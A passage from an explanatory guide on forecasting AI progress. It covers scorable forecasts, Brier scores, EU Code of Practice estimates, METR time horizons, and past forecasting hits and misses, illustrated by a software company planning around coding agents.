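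| Clients don't order much more | No date | Lower prices may bring in more work |

The effect can't arrive before the slowest dated item is finished, which here means spring 2029 to spring 2030. Another doubling of AI progress would bring that date forward, but only to the point where the contracts became the obstacle. The company can shorten the wait more easily by renegotiating early and by practising the new checking method on short tickets that agents can already do. It should also note which items have to follow one another, because their delays add up. The contracts can run out during those delays.

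Even this date is a little early, because all three dated items must be met. If they are independent, each needs about a 79% chance of being met by a given day for the chance of all three to be 50%. The last row may never come true, in which case the company keeps all ten posts and sells more software.

The same procedure gives a more urgent answer for another effect: "An attacker using AI agents breaks into our clients' data." The attacker needs a capable model, which is already cheap, and one unpatched system at the company. Both may be available today. The company can put off its decision about junior posts until the next hiring round, but it should patch its systems this week.

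## Write a forecast that can be scored, and learn from earlier ones

The software company's planning range for its decision is mid-2028 to mid-2029, but nobody can score a range by itself. A scorable forecast states a measurable event, a date, and a probability or an interval. It should also state the assumption its number depends on most and an observation that would change that number, so that the company can discover a mistake before 2028.

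A forecast that can be scored takes longer to write than a vague one like "The new coding agents are a big deal and could soon do much of our juniors' work." Someone who wrote the vague one in 2026 could claim in 2028 to have been right whether the company employed no juniors or twenty.

| Part | The company's forecast |
|---|---|
| Event | The best AI model on public sale completes at least 16 of 20 old two-week tickets that the company has kept private. The people who wrote the original fixes judge the results and spend less than a day on each |
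| Date | By 30 June 2028 |
| Probability | 30% |
| Main assumption | Time horizons on the company's own work keep doubling every 110 to 153 days |
| What would change it | In June 2027, the best model completes fewer than 18 of the company's 30 eight-hour tickets |

The 30% comes from the planning range, whose middle is the end of 2028. Forecasts this far ahead are typically off by about a year. If the errors follow a bell curve, the chance that the event happens by mid-2028 is 31%.

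The last row assumes that today's best model completes 15 of the 30 eight-hour tickets. If its horizon doubles every 110 to 153 days, METR's curve predicts that it will complete 21 to 23 by the end of June 2027. If the result is below 18, the company should cut its 30% to perhaps 15%, although the low result could still be bad luck.

Luck affects the final test too. A model that truly succeeds 80% of the time has a 63% chance of completing 16 or more of 20 tickets, while one that succeeds 70% of the time has a 24% chance. The company is therefore forecasting a test score, which is slightly different from the model's ability.

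Even a vague event can get a usable definition. In January, Cotra gave a 10% chance that AI companies would fully automate AI research by the end of 2026. She defined full automation as the point at which firing every researcher and engineer would slow progress by only 25%. Nobody will run that experiment, but the definition makes it fairly clear that the event hasn't happened.

Anthropic's best-known forecast is harder to judge. In March 2025 the company told the White House's science office that it expected "powerful AI" in late 2026 or early 2027, with intellectual abilities at least equal to those of Nobel Prize winners in most disciplines. In *What's up with Anthropic predicting AGI by early 2027?*, Ryan Greenblatt of the AI safety nonprofit Redwood Research tried to make the prediction measurable and explained why he doubted it. The forecast period has now begun, and there is evidence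 on both sides. AI agents have solved a famous problem about fluid flow, but none of six leading models met Epoch AI's standard for its own employees on any task. Anthropic also gave no probability, so its forecast can't be scored.

A precise forecast can still be useless if no decision depends on it. In *Hurdles of using forecasting as a tool for making sense of AI progress*, Sempere complains that forecasting websites ask how many papers on language processing will appear by 2030, when hardly anyone would act differently on the answer. *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* (Sarma, Bhatt and colleagues, 2026), a report for the research organisation RAND, suggests tying plans to observable triggers, such as AI completing software projects of several weeks without help. METR's measure is at about a work week and doubling every few months, so a planner who adopts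 that trigger should already know what to do when it is met.

### How the Brier score works

The usual mark for a yes-or-no forecast is the *Brier score*:

score = (p − o)²

Here p is the probability the forecaster gave, and o is 1 if the event happened and 0 if it didn't. A lower score is better, and a forecaster's overall score is the average over all questions. Someone who always answers 50% gets 0.25.

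If no model passes the company's test by June 2028, its 30% forecast scores 0.3² = 0.09. If one does, the forecast scores 0.7² = 0.49. Suppose that the true chance really is 30%. The company should then expect

0.3 × 0.49 + 0.7 × 0.09 = 0.21

If it had said 5% to sound confident, its expected score would be 0.3 × 0.9025 + 0.7 × 0.0025, or 0.27. No other answer scores better on average than the honest 30%, which is why forecasting contests use this kind of score.

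A score means little without something to compare it with. Sempere cites experts who scored 0.07 on 25-year forecasts of slow-moving political conditions, and in effect calls that not terrible. But if an event happens 5% of the time, someone who knows only that rate and forecasts 5% every time will score about 0.05.

Sempere also explains why a forecast of "nothing will change" looks so good for so long. Suppose a disaster has a 2% chance of striking each year. One forecaster says 2% every year and another says 0%. Through 49 quiet years, the second has a perfect record and the first a slightly worse one. If the disaster comes in year 50, the first forecaster moves ahead only then, with a total score of 0.98 against 1.00, where lower is better.

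The score also lets us compare people with AI models. In *Evaluating LLMs on Real-World Forecasting Against Expert Forecasters*, Lu (2025) gave AI models 464 questions from the forecasting website Metaculus. The best models appeared to beat the crowd but did significantly worse than a group of expert forecasters. The models dated from mid-2025, so the result is weak evidence about those on sale now.

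### What Europe asks developers to forecast

Developers of the most capable models face a version of this exercise in the European Union. The AI Act gives them extra duties to control "systemic risks", such as large-scale cyberattacks or loss of control over a model. They can show compliance by signing the AI Office's *Code of Practice* (2025).

Companies that sign the code divide each of these risks into tiers and describe the safeguards each tier needs. For each risk, they also estimate when they will have a model that exceeds the highest tier any of their models has reached. The estimate may be a range of dates or a probability distribution, and may draw on surveys and other companies' forecasts. Companies must justify the estimate and state their assumptions and uncertainties. They should also consider the direction of research and adoption when they identify risks, so the code accepts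 trends as evidence.

That covers most of the company's table above. But the measure doesn't require companies to name an observation that would change the estimate, and it allows a range without a probability. Companies must review their frameworks at least once a year, but the review covers whether the safeguards are adequate and whether the company has followed its own rules, and doesn't include scoring last year's estimate. Companies give the AI Office the full framework and publish summaries only where necessary, so outsiders may never see the numbers.

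The AI Office can see developers' estimates, and it gained the power to enforce the AI Act's rules for general-purpose AI models on 2 August 2026. It sent developers its first formal requests for information three weeks later, according to Mätzler's *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information*. If the office keeps the estimates for a few years, it could become the first regulator with a scored record of what developers expected.

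METR's *Example Safety and Security Framework (Draft)* (2025) provides a form for the required forecast. The developer fills in the probability of exceeding its current tier within a stated number of months, then the dates by which it sees a 10%, 50% and 90% chance of doing so. METR also suggests measurable tiers. A model reaches one tier for AI research when it succeeds half the time on realistic machine learning projects that take an expert at least eight hours, or when it more than doubles researchers' speed.

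We can test the form by filling it in as of August 2025, when METR wrote it, and comparing the forecast with what happened. GPT-5's horizon was then 2 hours 17 minutes, so eight hours was 1.8 doublings away. The middle estimate would have been eight months at that year's pace of about 135 days per doubling, or twelve and a half months at the long-run pace of about 210 days. Claude Opus 4.6, with an estimated horizon of 12 hours, came out after six months. A range of five to fifteen months would have included that date. A single date from the long-run trend would have been half a year late.

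Even this clear-looking tier is open to dispute, because METR's test tasks are tidier than "realistic projects". METR estimated in October 2026 that Anthropic's progress had doubled, so the second half of the definition may have been met only recently, if at all. Two tests joined by "or" can be met at very different times, so it is better to give each its own date.

### Forecasts that were too low

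In August 2021 Jacob Steinhardt, a computer scientist at the University of California, Berkeley, paid forecasters on the platform Hypermind to predict the best scores on four benchmarks. *AI forecasting one year in* (Steinhardt, 2022) compared the first year's predictions with the results. On MATH, a set of competition mathematics problems, the best score was 6.9% when the contest began. The forecasters expected 12.7% by 30 June 2022, and the result was 50.3%. On MMLU, which uses multiple-choice exam questions, they expected 57.1% and the result was about 68%. Both results were far out in the tails of the forecasters' predicted distributions.

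Log-odds give a fairer comparison of the MATH figures because percentages distort growth near zero. The forecasters expected a rise of 0.67, but the actual rise was 2.61, almost four times as much.

They had little trend data, because the test had been run on only a couple of models. Steinhardt had thought their forecasts were aggressive, and someone had told his group that the test was pointless because it was so far beyond what models could do. A separate team of well-regarded forecasters, whom he paid about $2,500, had put a score of 50% near the optimistic end of its range for 2026.

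The size of the miss depended partly on timing. Google published the record-breaking result on the day the forecasts fell due, and if it had published a day later, the forecasts would have been too high. Progress was also slower than forecast on one of the four tests, which used images altered to fool the model.

The following year's forecast was more accurate. Steinhardt (2023), in *AI forecasting two years in*, reports that the June 2023 result for MATH, 69.6%, fell at the 41st percentile of his forecast. He had combined the trend with a list of specific improvements he expected, and several of them happened. He forgot one important improvement, which is that larger models usually get more training data.

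The largest test of this kind is the 2022 Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament. Its 169 participants included specialists and "superforecasters", people with excellent records in earlier contests. The Forecasting Research Institute's *What did forecasters get right and wrong in the largest existential risk forecasting tournament?* gives the probabilities they had assigned to what later happened in AI.

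| Outcome | Specialists | Superforecasters |
|---|---|---|
| Score reached on MATH | 21.4% | 9.3% |
| Score reached on MMLU | 25% | 7.2% |
| Score reached on QuALITY, a reading test | 43.5% | 20.1% |
| Gold-level result at the Mathematical Olympiad by July 2025 | 8.6% | 2.3% |

If we treat the last row as a yes-or-no question, the superforecasters' Brier score was 0.95 and the specialists' was 0.84. Both are far worse than the 0.25 they would have scored by forecasting 50%. One miss shouldn't discredit a forecaster, but all four forecasts missed in the same direction.

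By January 2026 Cotra had a trend to forecast from, but her middle estimate of 24 hours for the year-end time horizon looked too low within weeks. She had relied on the slow long-run trend, and she later noticed that she had also counted from January instead of from Opus 4.5's release date, which left out a month. The faster trend since 2024 would have given 43 hours, and the pace of 2025 alone would have given 54. She concluded that the previous year would have been a better guide than the previous seven.

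Forecasters who expected superhuman AI later have been moving their dates closer. In November 2026 the forecasting group Sentinel moved its date from 2031 to about 2028, as Nextgov/FCW reported in *'I was seriously wrong'*. The AI Futures Project now expects a superhuman AI researcher in 2027. Neither date has arrived, so these revisions show that the forecasters think their earlier dates were wrong but don't prove it.

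### Forecasts that were too high

Herbert Simon's ten-year forecast for computer chess took forty years to come true. In 1965 he made a bolder forecast that within twenty years machines would be able to do any work a person can do. He had a few impressive programs to go on but no measured series, so the forecast's failure is stronger evidence against judging by first steps than against extrapolating a trend.

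In 2016 Geoffrey Hinton, a pioneer of neural networks, said that hospitals should stop training radiologists. He said it was obvious that deep learning would do better than them within five years, or perhaps ten. Ten years have now passed, and hospitals still train and hire radiologists, whose job includes more than reading scans.

A more recent miss involved the same measure that Cotra used. In Redwood Research's *My AGI timeline updates from GPT-5 (and 2025 so far)* (2025), Greenblatt recalls that he had seen good arguments for very fast progress in 2025, since companies were greatly expanding reinforcement learning and starting much larger training runs. In the fast case, models would have had an eight-hour horizon by August, but GPT-5's was less than a third of that. Progress had been somewhat faster than the historical rate, without the large jumps that the fast case needed. He cut his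 probability of fully automated AI research by the start of 2029 from about 25% to 15%.

Greenblatt then expected horizons to double about every 170 days for the next two years. Starting from GPT-5's 214 minutes on METR's January tasks, that rate gives about 24 hours by late November 2026, when the best models could reportedly do tasks of about 40 hours. He had lowered his expectations after a slow summer, and progress then sped up. Cotra raised hers after Opus 4.6, guessing that the horizon would pass 100 hours by the end of 2026, which now looks too high. Two cases can't establish a pattern, but both suggest moving a forecast only part of the way toward what one new model implies.

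*AI 2027*, the AI Futures Project's scenario from April 2025, is unusual in giving dated, numerical predictions for each stage. The group graded the first of these in early 2026 and estimated that measured progress in 2025 was about 65% of the scenario's pace. Most of the predictions without numbers were roughly on schedule. The scenario placed a superhuman coder in March 2027, 23 months after publication. At 65% of the pace, that would take 35 months and arrive in March 2028. This would be a modest miss for such an aggressive forecast, though Naam, using OpenAI's and Google's internal figures for comparison, put actual progress much further behind. The group also chose which predictions to grade and how to combine them, and a sceptic might have chosen differently.

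### Trend against no change

We can use the time horizon to directly compare judging by the trend with judging by current output. The table compares the earlier one-year projections from Claude Opus 4.5, Cotra's forecasts, and a forecast of no change with the reported time horizon of 40 hours.

| Forecast for late 2026 | Hours | Error against 40 hours |
|---|---|---|
| No change from Opus 4.5 | 5.3 | 7.5 times too low |
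| Trend since 2019 | 19 | 2.1 times too low |
| Cotra in January | 24 | 1.7 times too low |
| Trend since 2023 | 37 | 1.1 times too low |
| Trend since 2024 | 92 | 2.3 times too high |
| Cotra after Opus 4.6 | Over 100 | At least 2.5 times too high |

Every trend line beat a forecast of "no change" by a wide margin, even those that started from a poorly chosen year. The figure of 40 is approximate, and Cotra's forecasts run to the end of December, but neither could reverse that result.

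In the 2022 tournament, individual forecasters failed to beat either of two simple rules over all 38 questions that had come due. One rule predicted no change, and the other extended the current trend. Taking the median of everyone's forecasts helped a lot, but the combined forecast still showed only weak signs of beating the no-change rule and no sign of beating the trend rule. Most of the questions weren't about AI. Many concerned rare events that didn't happen or quantities that move slowly, and on such questions both rules do well and give nearly the same answer. The tournament therefore supports using a simple rule but doesn't help much in choosing between these two.

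For jobs, predicting "no change" has been more accurate so far. Someone who looked at hospitals in 2016 and predicted that they would still need radiologists in 2026 would have made a better forecast than Hinton did.

### Capability and consequences

This suggests that forecasters may expect too little of AI's abilities and too much of its effects. Benchmark scores rose faster than forecasters predicted in the contests of 2021 and 2022, while radiologists kept their jobs and driverless cars arrived later than expected. The tournament's forecasters also underestimated AI test scores but overestimated climate technology, which is outside AI and has to be built and paid for. Superforecasters' median estimate was that industrial plants would capture 0.32 million tonnes of carbon dioxide from the air in 2024, but the actual figure was 0.01 million.

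The exceptions are too large to support a rule. Simon, the fast case for 2025 and *AI 2027* all predicted too much capability. Branwen underestimated the consequences when he predicted, months before ChatGPT's release, that technology giants would keep their models away from the public. The direction of the capability errors seems to depend on who made the forecast. Forecasts from crowds and generalists were too low, while those from people with a detailed theory of fast progress were sometimes too high.

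Experts already allow for a gap between ability and effect, and may allow too much. Sarma and colleagues cite a large 2023 survey of AI researchers whose middle estimate was 2047 for machines that outperform people at every task and 2116, 69 years later, for the full automation of labour. A year earlier, the estimate for full automation had been 2164. A 48-year shift in one year shows that the estimate was imprecise, and changes in wording alone can move answers to the same question by ten to fifteen years. A forecaster should therefore forecast the ability and the effect separately, because if a single forecast covers both and fails, it will be unclear which part to correct.

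### Forgotten failures

The cases above aren't a fair sample. People remember Simon and Hinton because they were famous and wrong, but nobody keeps a list of the obscure researchers who predicted in 1965 that computers would still be poor at most jobs in 1985. People also forget failed extrapolations and many predictions of a plateau. One exception is the sigmoid that put AI's midpoint in June 2025, which failed within weeks. Sempere quotes the writer Dan Luu, who found that poor predictors often pick out a few of their successes and use them to promote their next predictions.

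Contests avoid this problem because the organisers fix the questions in advance and score every answer, but the organisers still choose what to ask. A benchmark that starts at 6.9% has plenty of room to rise and hardly any to fall, so a surprising result is likely to be a high one. The four misses in the table also aren't independent evidence, since the same improvement in language models led to all of them. Sarma and colleagues name the shortage of forecasts that have come due as one of the field's main weaknesses.

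The most dependable finding concerns the width of intervals. Nicholas Carlini, who collected forecasts about AI from his readers, found that people tend to be overconfident and make their intervals too narrow. Steinhardt noticed the same in specialists. Their middle estimate for MATH in 2024 was almost identical to his, but they put the 95th percentile at a score of 95%, while he put it at 97.5%. A year later, Metaculus gave a 15% chance that the result would pass the specialists' limit, which should have been 5%, and a 7% chance that it would pass his. (Some narrow intervals aren't the forecaster's fault. Hypermind's website limited how wide a forecast could be.)

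A forecaster with a track record can correct for this. Suppose only half of the outcomes fell inside a forecaster's 80% intervals. On a bell curve, an 80% interval extends 1.28 standard deviations on either side of the middle and a 50% interval extends 0.67, so the forecaster should make the next intervals 1.28 / 0.67, or about 1.9, times as wide. Time horizon intervals should be widened on a logarithmic scale, which would turn Cotra's January range of 15 to 40 hours into about 10 to 63. There is no evidence that she needs such a large correction, but a first-time forecaster might.

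The software company can build its own record by writing down three forecasts for every question: its own, the one the trend implies, and the one that assumes no change. If the gap between two methods' Brier scores typically varies by 0.3 from question to question, an average advantage of 0.05 takes about 140 questions to show up reliably. The quickest way to reach that number is to ask small questions that can be scored every quarter, such as whether the next model will complete 20 of the 30 tickets, or do so for less than a set price. Forecasts about the same model tend to be right or wrong together, so the company should spread its questions over different models and kinds of work.
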